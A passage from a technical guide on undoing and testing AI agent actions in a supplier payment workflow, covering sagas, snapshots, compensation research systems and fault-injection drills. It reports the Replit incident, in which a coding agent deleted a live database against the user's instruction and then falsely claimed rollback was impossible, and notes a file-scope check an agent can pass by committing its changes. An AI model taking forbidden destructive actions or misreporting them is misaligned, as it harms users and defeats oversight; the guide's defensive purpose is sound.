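A tool that nobody has classified should count as irreversible. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that there is nothing to undo if the system finds no compensating tool. This default is meant to avoid errors over harmless actions such as printing, which has no opposite. But it is dangerous for a payment tool, and a company with a dozen tools can classify them all by hand. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) is stricter than *RAC* and requires every step that changes anything to have either a compensation or a check that can stop it.

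### What a snapshot restores

A snapshot covers only the system it was taken from. The easiest state to copy is the agent's own, including its context and its place in the job, and many agent frameworks save this automatically. Restoring it can return the agent to a point before it paid an invoice, for example, but doesn't reverse the payment.

The restored agent has no record of that payment and may make it again. Mohammadi and colleagues measured a similar effect in a simulated task with two emails that should have waited for approval. Over 600 runs, agents without protection sent all 1,200 emails. Agents that returned to a snapshot after each fault and tried again sent 1,351, because some retries resent an email. Atomix held back all of the emails.

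A snapshot can also miss important data. In the same researchers' tests on websites, the snapshots included the page, the browsing history and any half-completed forms, but not the data on the website's server.

An agent can lose track of what has already happened even without a restore. In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) gave several models a scheduling puzzle in which a driver reached Boston airport at 12:40. After a traffic alert at 1:00, DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which he left for the airport at 1:05. An agent that replanned a payment run this way could treat a settled payment as still due.

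Restoring a snapshot of a shared system has the same drawback as restoring the ledger. Suppose the company copies its supplier table at 13:00, colleagues then update nine records, and someone restores the copy at 14:30 to undo one change by the agent. All nine updates disappear. It is safer to restore only the records that the run changed, after confirming that nobody has edited them since.

### The Replit database

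In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin said publicly at the time that he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

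A user who believed the agent's false claim might have spent weeks rebuilding the deleted records by hand, or given up on them. The plan should therefore list where each snapshot is and who can restore it. That person should attempt the restore regardless of what the agent reports.

Wrongly treating a payment as reversible would be worse than wrongly treating it as irreversible, because the agent may then make the payment too readily. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a system in which ordinary software determines whether a proposed change is reversible, so the model cannot certify its own work as safe.

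### Compensation and the saga pattern

Most of the supplier workflow's actions need compensation, and the saga pattern is the standard way to organise it. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced sagas in 1987 for database jobs that take too long to run as a single transaction.

Chang and Geng explain in *SagaLLM* that a saga divides a job into steps T1 to Tn. Each step is a small transaction that either takes full effect or has no effect, and each has a compensating transaction, C1 to Cn. If a step fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, if the fourth of five steps fails, the sequence is T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1.

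For one supplier invoice, the pairs are as follows.

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| T1: post the ledger entry | C1: post the opposite entry |
| T2: submit the payment | C2: cancel the payment or ask the bank to recall it |
| T3: send the payment notice | C3: send a correction |

A rollback undoes the most recent step first because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. If the company reversed the ledger entry first, its books would show an unpaid bill while the payment was still under way, and a clerk might pay it again.

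Changing the order is sometimes justified. A strict saga would begin with the correction to the supplier, but the company can't write an accurate one until it knows what has happened to the payment, and recalling the payment becomes less likely to succeed with every minute. In this workflow, the company should deal with the payment first, then the ledger and then the supplier, and the plan should record that order.

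#### Writing and authorising a compensation

A compensation needs more detail than "refund the payment". The plan's entry for a settled payment could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Ask the bank to recall the payment |
| Information needed | The bank's reference for the payment, the amount, the receiving account and the reason |
| Authorised by | Treasury manager, for this payment only |
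| Time limit | 15 minutes after someone confirms that the account is wrong |
| Possible cost | The bank's fee, or the whole amount if the recall fails |
| Proof of completion | The money appears on the company's bank statement |
| If it fails | The finance director decides whether to pursue a claim |

When software makes a payment, it has to save the bank's reference, because staff may not be able to find it quickly later. Perera and colleagues give the example of a flight booking, which an agent can cancel only with the confirmation reference.

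An authorisation should apply only to the exact amount and account that the person approved. While designing an experiment, Arslan found that Janus had linked each approval to an attempt at a step, but not to what the step would do. An approval for 100 could therefore count for 1,000,000. The system had already passed all its own checks. If anyone changes the details of a refund after approval, the company should require a new approval.

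### Where sagas break down

The saga pattern assumes that compensations eventually succeed, but a bank can refuse a payment recall. Atomix retries a failed compensation up to three times and then logs it for an operator, while Janus sets the whole job aside. In RAC's published algorithm, the first failed compensation ends the rollback and produces an error report, so effects of earlier steps may remain. With any method, the system must notify the next owner of the failure directly, since a log entry may go unread. The compensation also needs its own idempotency key, or a repeated refund request could pay the customer twice.

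Other people may change the affected records between a step and its compensation. If a clerk has applied a credit note to one of the agent's ledger entries, reversing the entry would leave the credit note attached to a bill that the books no longer treat as paid. Mnemosyne checks for this kind of dependency and rejects a compensation that would undo something later work depends on.

Atomix prevents some conflicts by making agents that use the same data take turns. In simulated tests with two to eight agents, the final data was always correct with Atomix and never correct without this control. However, Atomix can only coordinate programs that go through it, so it can't prevent conflicts with a clerk who edits the ledger directly. The locks in the handover record cover direct edits.

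Compensation also can't change what people have already done in response to an action. A supplier that receives a false payment notice may release the next delivery, and a later correction won't bring the goods back. The plan should specify who calls a supplier that may have acted on a false notice.

Finally, an idempotency key can fail to prevent a duplicate payment because a restored agent may word its request slightly differently. The original request might refer to "INV-871" and the new one to "Invoice 0871". If software calculates the key from the full text, the new request gets a new key and the bank accepts a second payment. The key should instead come from details that don't vary, such as the company's own number for the invoice. If staff cancel a payment and deliberately make a new one, they need to issue a new key.

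### Who chooses the compensation

The few agent systems that can roll back external effects differ in how much they leave to the model.

SagaLLM lets a model write the compensations, and a separate validation agent checks them. RAC logs every tool call and uses the log to decide which actions to undo and in what order. It takes the compensating tool from the developer's settings or the tool's own description, and uses a model to choose one only if neither specifies it. In Atomix, the programmer who connects a tool also writes its compensation.

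STRATUS (Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups actions into small transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. According to Kang and colleagues, an undo agent keeps a list of the executed actions, and the system keeps or reverses them based on a measure of severity. This could work for a technical fault that shows up in measurements within minutes. It is less suitable for payments, since a payment to the wrong account may look normal until a supplier complains.

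| System | Who chooses the compensation | When effects leave the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A model, with a second agent checking | When each step runs |
| RAC | The log sets the actions and order; the developer, the tool's description or a model supplies the compensating tool | When each step runs |
| Atomix | The programmer | After the whole transaction is safe, if software can hold the effect; otherwise immediately |
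| STRATUS | An undo agent, from its list of executed actions | When each step runs, with a decision afterwards to keep or reverse it |

#### What the experiments found

The evidence for SagaLLM is thin. Chang and Geng compared it with four models on four planning puzzles, such as getting relatives to a dinner on time. They describe the models' mistakes in detail but report no success rates. The puzzles involved schedules, so a "compensation" meant changing a plan rather than cancelling a booking or a payment.

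Perera and colleagues tested RAC on simulated services, mainly with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared it with a plain agent, the same agent with recovery instructions in its prompt, and SagaLLM. RAC and SagaLLM each succeeded on 97% of simulated airline tasks, compared with 82% for the plain agent. Handing a customer over to a human could count as a success.

The researchers then added three tasks with failures that the prompt did not mention. Each system attempted each task three times.

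| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine fails briefly, and a retry works | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine fails permanently, and the agent must stop cleanly | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails, and the agent must cancel the other two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

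The flight task is the closest to the supplier case, but RAC's result there is weaker than it looks. When the researchers repeated the task with the stronger model GPT-5.4, every system failed all three attempts. They also report 15 compensations for RAC with the original model, although the task required only two cancellations. A real airline could charge a fee for each unnecessary cancellation.

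SagaLLM had a similar problem on a larger scale. In an extra run of the permanent machine failure without the usual limits, it replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM because its published code did not work until the researchers repaired it. Even so, a company should limit the number of automatic compensations in a run, just as it limits repair attempts.

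The Atomix experiments used real test websites and desktop software, as well as a customer-service benchmark with simulated customers. The researchers made 30% of tool calls fail, compared with the 1% to 10% they consider usual.

| Tasks completed | Atomix | Snapshot and retry | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 57% | 53% | 3% |
| Desktop software | 37% | 37% | 0% |
| Customer service | 54% | 41% | 0% |

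The unprotected agents had no automatic retries, which probably explains most of their poor results. Compared with snapshots, Atomix had a clear advantage only in customer service. The better reason to use it is that it holds back emails and other effects that nobody can undo. But the prototype keeps its record of completed requests in memory, so a crash could erase it and allow duplicates.

For payments, it is safest to have a person write and approve the compensation before launch, and to use a log to determine which actions need it. A model can help draft compensations before launch because staff have time to check them then, unlike during a failure.

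### Checking before the effect

Mnemosyne and Janus check actions before they take effect, so less has to be undone. In Mnemosyne, a model can only propose an action. Fixed software compares the proposal with written rules and the current state of the job, and only accepted actions enter the permanent record. An outbox then sends them to outside services. Repairs and compensations go through the same check.

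Chang and Geng compared this with ordinary safeguards in Temporal, a widely used workflow engine. They tested one valid repair and three harmful proposals that were correctly formatted. Temporal's safeguards accepted all three harmful proposals, while the version with Mnemosyne's check rejected them and kept the valid repair. One harmful proposal would have removed the evidence of a problem without solving it. A clerk would do the same by changing the supplier record to match invoice 24, which would clear the alarm but leave the payment going to the wrong account.

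The researchers designed the cases to test their own rules, and most of their other tests used fixed programs instead of live models. In a small trial with four live models, the check accepted 24 of 40 proposals made partway through a job and rejected 16. None of the accepted proposals broke the rules, but the check would also accept a harmful action that the rules don't cover.

Janus writes each proposal and the decision on it to a signed log before the action can take effect. Arslan tested it on 50 invented loan applications, using one model and a lending limit of €5,000. The model approved no loans above the limit when its instructions included the limit, but approved six when only the company's policy contained it. An ordinary agent paid all six, and Janus paid none.

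Arslan acknowledges that a simple rule would also have stopped the ordinary agent. Janus adds a reliable record of what the agent proposed and why a check allowed or refused it. The accounts payable manager could have used that record to identify exactly which actions to consider undoing. In this experiment, however, enforcement relied on the agent's own program to comply with each refusal. Janus can also hold the action itself, and a payment workflow should use that option.

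Arslan also ran five cases in which a loan had been paid out before the notice to the customer failed. Janus arranged a refund in all five. This is encouraging, but with only five cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

### Undoing the supplier payments

At 14:50, the accounts payable manager reaches the supplier on the phone number in the verified record. The supplier has not changed banks and does not recognise the account ending 9082. The bank's payment list shows that both earlier payments to this supplier also went to that account. The invoices for those payments had passed the account check, so the agent must have taken the account number from somewhere else. Someone has to find out where before the agent runs again, but dealing with the payments is more urgent.

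1. **Cancel the suspended payment.** The treasury manager cancels the payment of £6,200 and waits for the bank to confirm it.
2. **Request a recall of the settled payment.** The treasury manager reports the payment of £8,400 to the bank as suspected fraud. The recall may fail if the recipient has already moved the money.
3. **Reverse the two ledger entries.** The accounts payable manager posts the opposite entries, so the ledger shows both bills as unpaid again. An additional entry records the £8,400 as money to recover, because otherwise the ledger would show more cash than the bank does.
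4. **Send two corrections.** The manager writes to the address in the verified supplier record. One message explains that the company has cancelled a payment, and the other that a payment went to the wrong account. Both confirm that the company still owes the money.
5. **Recheck the other six suspended payments.** A clerk compares the account and amount in the bank's copy of each instruction with the supplier record and the approved invoice. All six match, and the treasury manager releases them before 17:30.
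6. **Check the other three settled payments.** These also match, so nobody changes them.

The 12 ledger entries without a payment stay in place, and their payments remain on hold. Once the company has confirmed the correct account, it can pay the supplier's two bills again with new idempotency keys. It should do this without waiting for the recall, because the supplier is not responsible for the mistake.

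### Why not undo the whole batch?

RAC would undo everything the run had done, so nobody would need to decide which actions were faulty. But this would mean far more work for the supplier batch.

| Action | Selective | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel suspended payments | 1 | 7 |
| Request recalls | 1 | 4 |
| Reverse ledger entries | 2 | 23 |
| Send corrections | 2 | 11 |
| Total | 6 | 45 |

If each of these actions independently has a 2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 11% for six actions (1 − 0.98⁶) and 60% for 45 (1 − 0.98⁴⁵). Undoing the whole batch would also mean asking recipients to return three correct payments and retracting nine correct notices. The company would then have to make those payments again, with another chance of error each time.

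The main risk of a selective rollback is missing a faulty action, so the company has to check every item it leaves alone, as the clerk did with the six suspended and three settled payments. SagaLLM is designed to use a map of the dependencies between steps to find the smallest set to undo. In the supplier case, the useful links are the supplier, the receiving account and the source of the account number.

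In *Mnemosyne*, Chang and Geng simulated a machine breakdown in six factory schedules and compared a local repair with recalculating the rest of the schedule. Both methods produced workable schedules every time. The local repair changed an average of 7 operations, compared with 60 for the recalculation, although the recalculated schedules finished sooner. Recalling a payment is harder than changing a schedule, so the case for a limited rollback is stronger for payments.

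Undoing everything is the better choice if all the actions are restorable and nobody else has used the results. If the agent had only written 40 drafts, deleting them all would be quicker than looking for the bad ones. Undoing everything may also be necessary if the fault could have affected every item and staff have no independent record to check them against.

### Checking the result

After the corrections, someone who did not carry them out should compare the bank's records with the ledger. The records should show the following.

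| Record | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Bank: payments from this run | 4 settled, 6 released and 1 cancelled |
| Bank: account ending 9082 | 1 settled payment with an open recall request, and nothing pending |
| Ledger: original entries | 23, of which 2 have a matching reversal |
| Ledger: money to recover | £8,400 |
| Mail server: messages | 11 notices and 2 corrections |

The totals should also match. The bank has sent or released ten payments, which the ledger should show as nine paid bills and one amount to recover. The 21 ledger entries without a reversal should be those nine bills and the 12 still waiting for payment.

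The checker should compare each payment's reference, amount and receiving account, not just the totals, because two errors of the same size can cancel each other out. The checker should repeat the comparison the next morning, when the six released payments should have settled and any delayed request should have appeared.

The recall remains open until the £8,400 is back in the company's account or the finance director decides to write it off.

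## Testing the fallback before the workflow is relied on

The response to invoice 24 depended on an automatic hold, a manager who answered the alarm and a bank that accepted the suspension requests. A company that has never tried these steps has little reason to expect them to work. The company also has to pay 28 invoices without the agent, including 12 that have only a ledger entry and 16 that the agent never reached. The fallback is for accounts staff to process them by hand, and nobody knows how long that takes until they have tried it.

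### Four grades of evidence

| Grade | What people do | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Decide on the response and write it down | Every check has an owner, a containment step and a deadline | Whether any step works |
| Discussion exercise | Talk through an invented failure with the plan in hand | Missing steps, old phone numbers, two people who both think they decide | Whether a login works, or how long a step takes |
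| Drill in a test environment | Carry out the response on a copy of the workflow with a simulated bank | Times, mistakes and software defects | How the real bank and the real alarms behave |
| Controlled live drill | Cause a small, safe failure in the real system | Whether the real connections and permissions work | What happens in a large or unforeseen failure |

GitLab, which hosts software projects, had only the first grade of evidence for its database backups in January 2017. Its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) lists four procedures for copying the company's data. On the evening of January 31, an engineer who meant to clear a standby database deleted about 300 GB from the main one, and colleagues looked for a copy to restore.

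| Procedure | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Daily backup | The storage folder was empty, because the backup program was too old for the database and stopped with an error |
| Disk snapshots | Nobody had switched them on for the database servers |
| Standby database | Engineers had already wiped it while trying to repair it |
| Snapshots for the test environment | These worked, and an engineer had happened to take one six hours earlier for an unrelated experiment |

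Nobody had tested GitLab's backups because nobody was responsible for doing so. The backup program emailed an alert about each error, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages. GitLab had a usable snapshot only by luck, and copying it back took about 18 hours because the test environment used cheap, slow disks. GitLab lost six hours of changes, which it estimated affected 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

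A discussion exercise would probably have missed the empty backup folder, since everyone in the room believed the backups existed. One trial restore would have exposed it in minutes, and a full-size one would also have shown that a restore took 18 hours.

A test environment differs from the live system in ways that people forget. GitLab's test copy had slower disks and lacked some connections to customers' software. Engineers had removed those connections on purpose and then had to rebuild them. A simulated bank can also differ from the real one, because it behaves the way its programmer thinks the real bank does.

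Live drills cover that gap. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test of agents under stress, traces the practice of deliberately causing failures in live systems to Netflix, where engineers called it chaos engineering. A payment workflow needs a much gentler version. Some trading firms send small pilot trades to the market to see whether a new algorithm behaves as expected, according to the *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator. The company could do the same with £1 payments between its own accounts. It should do this only after the drill in the test environment has gone well, when fewer defects remain to cause real damage.

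### The faults to inject

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose and observing what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between agents, explains that many faults are too rare, timing-dependent or dangerous to study by waiting for them in live use. For the supplier workflow, six injected faults test the main steps of the plan.

| Fault | How to cause it | Expected result | Measurement |
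|---|---|---|---|
| The check fails | Put a wrong account number on one invoice | The software holds payments and notices within 2 seconds and suspends pending payments | Time to hold; actions that escaped |
| The check crashes | Take the supplier database offline | The software holds the work, records a verifier fault and uses no repair attempt | Time to hold; repair attempts used |
| The owner does not answer | Ask the manager on duty to ignore the alarm | The backup gets the alarm after 15 minutes and accepts within another 15 | Time to acceptance |
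| A credential is revoked mid-call | Revoke the agent's bank login after a payment request leaves and before the reply arrives | The software records the request as uncertain, and staff look it up with their own login | Time to a confirmed status; duplicate payments |
| A compensation fails | Make the simulated bank refuse a recall | The finance director gets the case, and staff complete the other corrections | Time to escalation; records restored correctly |
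| A request stays pending after the stop | Make the simulated bank delay a payment until the agent's process has ended | Staff find the payment on the bank's list and suspend it | Actions that escaped; time to discovery |

Time to hold is the time from the failed check to the last outbound action. Time to acceptance is the time from the first alarm until a person takes the case. An escaped action is an outbound action that occurs after the check has failed. To count the records restored correctly, someone has to write down the correct final state of every record before the drill begins.

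The first fault also shows whether the check can fail. Prompt Runner has a rule that rejects unsaved changes outside an approved set of files. If the agent saves its changes to the project's history, no unsaved changes remain, so the check passes regardless of which files the agent changed. A company could see such a check pass for months without noticing the flaw.

Reproducing some of these faults takes no special equipment. Prompt Runner comes with a simulated AI service that produces rate limits, dropped connections and other errors on demand, so users can rehearse a recovery without waiting for an outage.

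### What fault injection has found in agents

Published experiments suggest a seventh fault, in which a tool reports success but changes nothing. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) blocked an agent's change to an airline reservation, but the tool returned a success message. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent treated the change as made.

The researchers also recorded when each agent saw the unchanged reservation. In 17 of the 101 runs, the agent saw it before relying on the false message. In 27 it did so only afterwards, and in 57 it never did. The overall figure of 72% doesn't distinguish between these groups, which need different remedies. An agent that never looks may do better if software makes it reread the record, but one that has seen the evidence and ignores it needs a check it can't override.

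The behaviour also depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna detected the unchanged reservation before using the result in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro detected it in none of its 30. In the supplier drill, the simulated bank could confirm a suspension but leave the payment active. Staff would pass if they found the active payment on the payment list before it settled.

Another experiment shows why a drill should count the requests that still have no confirmed result at the end, as well as repeated actions. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected ten kinds of fault into a program that carries out agents' tool calls, in 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, the full version produced no repeated actions, while three simpler versions produced 117 each. Xu then switched off the step that consults the outside system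 after a crash. The program still repeated nothing, but in all 100 trials where it crashed just after acting, it could no longer determine whether the action had happened. This version would have passed a drill that counted only repeated actions.

The full version also had a weakness. When Xu stopped the program from saving its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it does not mark an action complete without that evidence. That is a defensible choice for payments, but before a real disk fills up, staff should find out how many unresolved cases they would have to handle.

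Moving to a more capable model is not a good reason to skip drills, because a larger model may handle tool faults no better than a smaller one. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of the open-weight model gpt-oss. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In 1,350 runs across three agent programs, the average task score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23 when the tools were faulty. The larger model lost about the same share of its score as the smaller one. It finished 91.1% of faulty runs, compared with 95.6% for the smaller, though that difference could be chance. Both models are well behind the strongest ones now available, so the result may not apply to those.

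The researchers chose their mix of faults from 57,240 discussions of problems and changes in 1,774 public software projects. About 71% of the injected faults were open error messages, and 19% were outputs that looked normal but were wrong. People tend to report faults they can reproduce, so a list based on these reports contains too few faults that occur only occasionally. A company's own incident log is a better source, and the company should drill rare faults first if they can cause the largest losses.

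#### Proof that the fault happened

An injected fault may never reach the agent. No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs that Iannillo and colleagues did with faults switched on, often because the agent had answered without using a tool. Excluding those runs raised the measured drop in score from 60% to 67%.

Xu could not use the results of 500 trials on each system because the logs did not prove whether a reply had actually been lost or delayed. Xu had to add receipts for each fault and run the trials again. A drill in which the fault never fired looks exactly like a success, so the evidence record needs a line proving that the fault fired.

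### A drill for the payment workflow

The full drill takes an afternoon and runs in a test environment with a test ledger, a test mail server and a simulated bank that can refuse, delay or falsely confirm requests. No message or payment from this environment can reach a real supplier.

1. **Prepare the faults.** Someone outside the accounts team chooses the invoice and the faults at random and writes down the expected final state of every record.
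2. **Announce the week.** Staff know which week the drill will take place but not the hour or the fault.
3. **Start the batch.** The agent begins to process 40 invoices, with a wrong account number on one of them.
4. **Test the alarm.** The manager on duty ignores it by arrangement, and the backup has to notice, accept the case and state from the handover record what needs a decision.
5. **Complicate the recovery.** The simulated bank refuses one recall and delivers one delayed payment after the agent has stopped.
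6. **Compare the records.** Someone who made none of the corrections compares the bank, the ledger and the sent messages with the list from the first step.
7. **Finish by hand.** Clerks process the remaining invoices without the agent while an observer times them.

Companies often leave out the last step, although it is the only one that tests the fallback. Suppose a clerk needs 15 minutes to process an invoice in full and 5 minutes if it already has a ledger entry, so the 28 waiting invoices take five hours. If the department can spare one clerk for two hours a day, the work will finish on the third day, too late for an invoice due tomorrow. The company would need to find more staff or ask some suppliers for extra time.

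The person running the drill must be able to end it at any moment. Participants also need an agreed phrase, such as "this is real", to signal an actual failure during the drill.

A short live drill then tests what the simulated bank can't. The company creates a dummy supplier that uses one of the company's own bank accounts, and gives the agent two £1 invoices from it. The first is correct, and the second has a different account number. The check should fail on the second invoice, and the software should suspend the first payment at the real bank. The treasury manager should warn the bank beforehand, or its fraud team may block the company's account.

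#### The evidence record

The record of the test-environment drill could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and place | 12 May 2026, 13:30 to 17:00, test environment |
| Versions | Account check 3; prompt 12; payment tool 2.4; gateway rules 8; plan 5; exact version name of the model |
| Injected faults | Wrong account on invoice 31; manager ignores the alarm; bank refuses one recall; bank delays one payment |
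| Proof that the faults happened | Check log at 13:52; alarm log; two entries in the simulated bank's log |
| Expected result | Hold within 2 seconds; no escaped actions; acceptance within 30 minutes; 9 records corrected |
| Observed result | Payments held after 1 second, notices after 40 seconds; 3 notices escaped; backup accepted after 26 minutes; 8 of 9 records correct |
| Participants | Accounts payable manager, treasury manager (backup), two clerks, engineer running the drill, internal auditor observing |
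| Defects | The notice tool bypasses the gateway; a clerk reversed an entry for the wrong supplier |
| Repairs | IT operations moves the notice tool behind the gateway; accounts payable manager adds the supplier number to the form; both by 19 May |
| Retest | 26 May, with different invoices: no escaped actions, 9 of 9 records correct |
| Valid until | 12 November 2026, or the first relevant change |

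This drill missed three of its four targets, but it was useful because it revealed that the notice tool had its own route to the mail server, which no one would have seen by reading the plan. If the record contained only "passed" after the retest, the next reader wouldn't know that this had been a weak point.

A retest has to vary the fault, because a repair may fix only the example that exposed it. When Arslan repaired the approval defect in Janus, the first fix left five other ways to attach an approval to the wrong amount. Arslan also tested Janus by killing its process, 144 times in one arrangement and 81 in another. These tests show whether records survive a crash, but however many are run, they can't reveal a defect like the approval one.

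### How often to hold drills

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives the most specific advice on timing. *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends a discussion exercise every quarter and a full drill twice a year, in which staff carry out the manual procedures outside the live system. Break-glass runbooks are step-by-step instructions for emergencies. AWS presents no data comparing this schedule with any other. Its claim that full drills catch everything the discussions miss is also too strong, because a drill with a simulated bank, for example, can't show how the real one behaves.

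AWS wants each runbook to include numerical triggers so that staff don't waste time debating whether the situation is bad enough. Its examples are an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes and a complete outage of 5 minutes. These suit a decision to start manual work, but they wouldn't stop a bad payment, since invoice 24 was only one failed check in 24, or about 4%. The payment hold needs its own trigger, a single mismatch. The fallback could start when the agent has been on hold for two hours and an invoice is due within two days.

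Runbooks should also be stored somewhere that doesn't depend on the agent system, with offline copies for the people on call. AWS calls storing a runbook on the failing system the most common and most dangerous mistake. GitLab normally ran its projects on its own website, so during its 2017 outage it had to publish the news through a separate private installation. A paper copy of the supplier plan, with the bank's telephone number, would cost almost nothing.

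Finally, AWS warns about procedures that only one or two people can carry out. A company can test for this by choosing the clerk for each drill at random. If the department always sends its most experienced clerk, the five-hour estimate may apply only to that person.

#### Algorithmic trading as a precedent

Investment firms that trade by algorithm have had legal duties of this kind for years under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The regulation doesn't apply to a company paying its suppliers, but several of its requirements would work well there too.

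Under the rules on "kill functionality", a trading firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to tell which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. This means the firm can cancel orders it has already sent, and the supplier workflow needs the same ability for its seven pending payments.

Every year, the firm must test whether its systems and controls, including this one, can withstand heavy traffic. The tests use twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months, and must not affect the live system. If the company's largest batch was 40 invoices, an equivalent test would trigger the hold during a batch of 80. A gateway that stops one payment in a second may take much longer when the queue is full.

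The firm must also test its continuity arrangements at least once a year and its emergency contacts "periodically", including outside trading hours. That minimum is half as frequent as AWS's full drills, and the European Commission's text doesn't include measurements to support it either.

Firms can test poorly even when the law requires them to test. In 2025, the FCA reviewed ten trading firms and found that some tested their algorithms without a documented procedure or with too narrow a range of market scenarios. At some firms, it was unclear who was responsible for the controls. GitLab had similar problems with its backups, though its business is much less closely regulated.

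### Changes that make the evidence expire

A drill tests the system as it was that day. If the company changes its prompt every month, a drill every six months leaves most versions untested. A drill record should therefore expire when the company makes a relevant change, even if its expiry date is later.

ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, offers a useful model in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). It advises firms to consider new tests after they retrain a model or change an algorithm's decision rules, scope, suppliers, alert thresholds or kill switch logic. A similar list for an agent workflow could look like this:

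| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model, including an update by its provider | How the agent reacts to errors and holds | All automated fault tests and one full drill |
| Prompt or description of a tool | Whether the agent checks its results | All automated fault tests |
| Tool, gateway or bank connection | Whether every outbound action passes the hold | Tests of the hold, and a small live drill |
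| Permission or login | Whether software can suspend payments and staff can cancel them | Revocation and cancellation tests |
| Check or threshold | Whether it catches errors, and how many false alarms it raises | Tests with known good and bad invoices |
| Staff, working hours or telephone system | Whether somebody answers and knows what to do | An unannounced alarm and a handover |

The table also shows which tests don't need repeating after a change. For example, a new duty manager doesn't affect the gateway, so the company can keep its evidence about the automatic hold and repeat only the alarm test.

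Removing a few words can make an agent less likely to catch a failure, and a manager could easily approve such an edit as a minor change of wording. When He and colleagues removed a cue that led agents to reread a reservation after changing it, the number of runs in which the agent reread it fell from 61 of 115 to 18, and the number in which it accepted the false success rose from 76 to all 115.

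ESMA also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The company should compare the current version with the one in the last evidence record, not just with last week's. That requires a change log. Trading firms have to record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

Changes made by the model's provider are the hardest to notice. The company should ask for a fixed model version where the provider offers one. Otherwise, it can run the automated fault tests every night and treat a sudden difference in the results as a sign that the model may have changed.

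### What a clean record proves

Suppose the response to a failed check has a true failure rate of *p*, and the company holds *n* independent drills. The chance that all of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence if every drill succeeds.

| Clean drills | Time needed at two a year | Failure rate that is still possible |
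|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 78% |
| 10 | 5 years | 26% |
| 20 | 10 years | 14% |
| 60 | 30 years | 5% |
| 300 | 150 years | 1% |

After 20 drills without a failure, the fallback's true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. If it were any higher, a run of 20 successes would happen less than 5% of the time. A single failure among the 20 raises the limit to about 22%. The same calculation works for response times. If the slowest of 20 managers took 12 minutes to accept a case, up to about 14% of future cases could take longer.

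These figures hold only if the drills are independent, and scripted drills rarely are. If the same clerk restores the same record in ten drills, the tenth adds little new evidence. A rough correction is to divide the number of drills by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of drills per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between drills of the same scenario. With a correlation of 0.5, 60 clean drills, ten for each of six scenarios, are equivalent to about 11 independent drills, and the possible failure rate rises from 5% to 24%.

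In Xu's repeated trials with lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions each repeated an action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version in none. If the trials were independent, the probability of such a result by chance would be about 1 in 10¹⁹. But the trials reused only 12 cases, of which 8 favoured the full version and 4 showed no difference. Xu's illustrative calculation by case gives a probability of about 0.8%, or roughly 10% after a strict correction for the 13 comparisons in that part of the study. The full version is very likely better, but the evidence is much weaker than the thousands of trials suggest.

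Drills also differ from real failures. Staff know a drill is coming, so they keep their phones nearby, and most drills take place in office hours with the full team present. The people who script the drill usually wrote the plan too, so they test the failures they have already thought of. The deletion at GitLab came after several hours of other database trouble, which is hard to script.

It helps to choose wait times and faults at random and to have an outsider write the script. The company can also test the software separately from the people. An automated test can make the check fail at a random point in a batch every night, and 300 varied runs without a problem would indicate that the automatic hold fails less than about 1% of the time in that version of the system. The company can't call the treasury manager that many times, and two drills a year can't show that somebody will answer the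 alarm. It should therefore test the automatic cancellation at 17:30, which is the default if nobody answers, as often as it tests the hold.

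## Restarting the workflow after a failure

The morning after invoice 24 failed, the bank's records match the ledger, the recall of the £8,400 is still open, and clerks are paying the waiting invoices by hand. As long as they can keep up, the company doesn't need to rush the agent back into service to clear the backlog.

AWS recommends that emergency runbooks include criteria for returning to automated operation, but it gives no examples and doesn't say who should approve the return.

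### Conditions for a restart

The agent's saved context explains the two earlier payments. The invoice mailbox contained a forged letter saying that the supplier had moved to an account ending 9082. The invoices for those payments had the correct account number, but the agent used the number from the letter in its payment instructions. The supplier confirms that it never sent invoice 24, on which the forger had put the new number.

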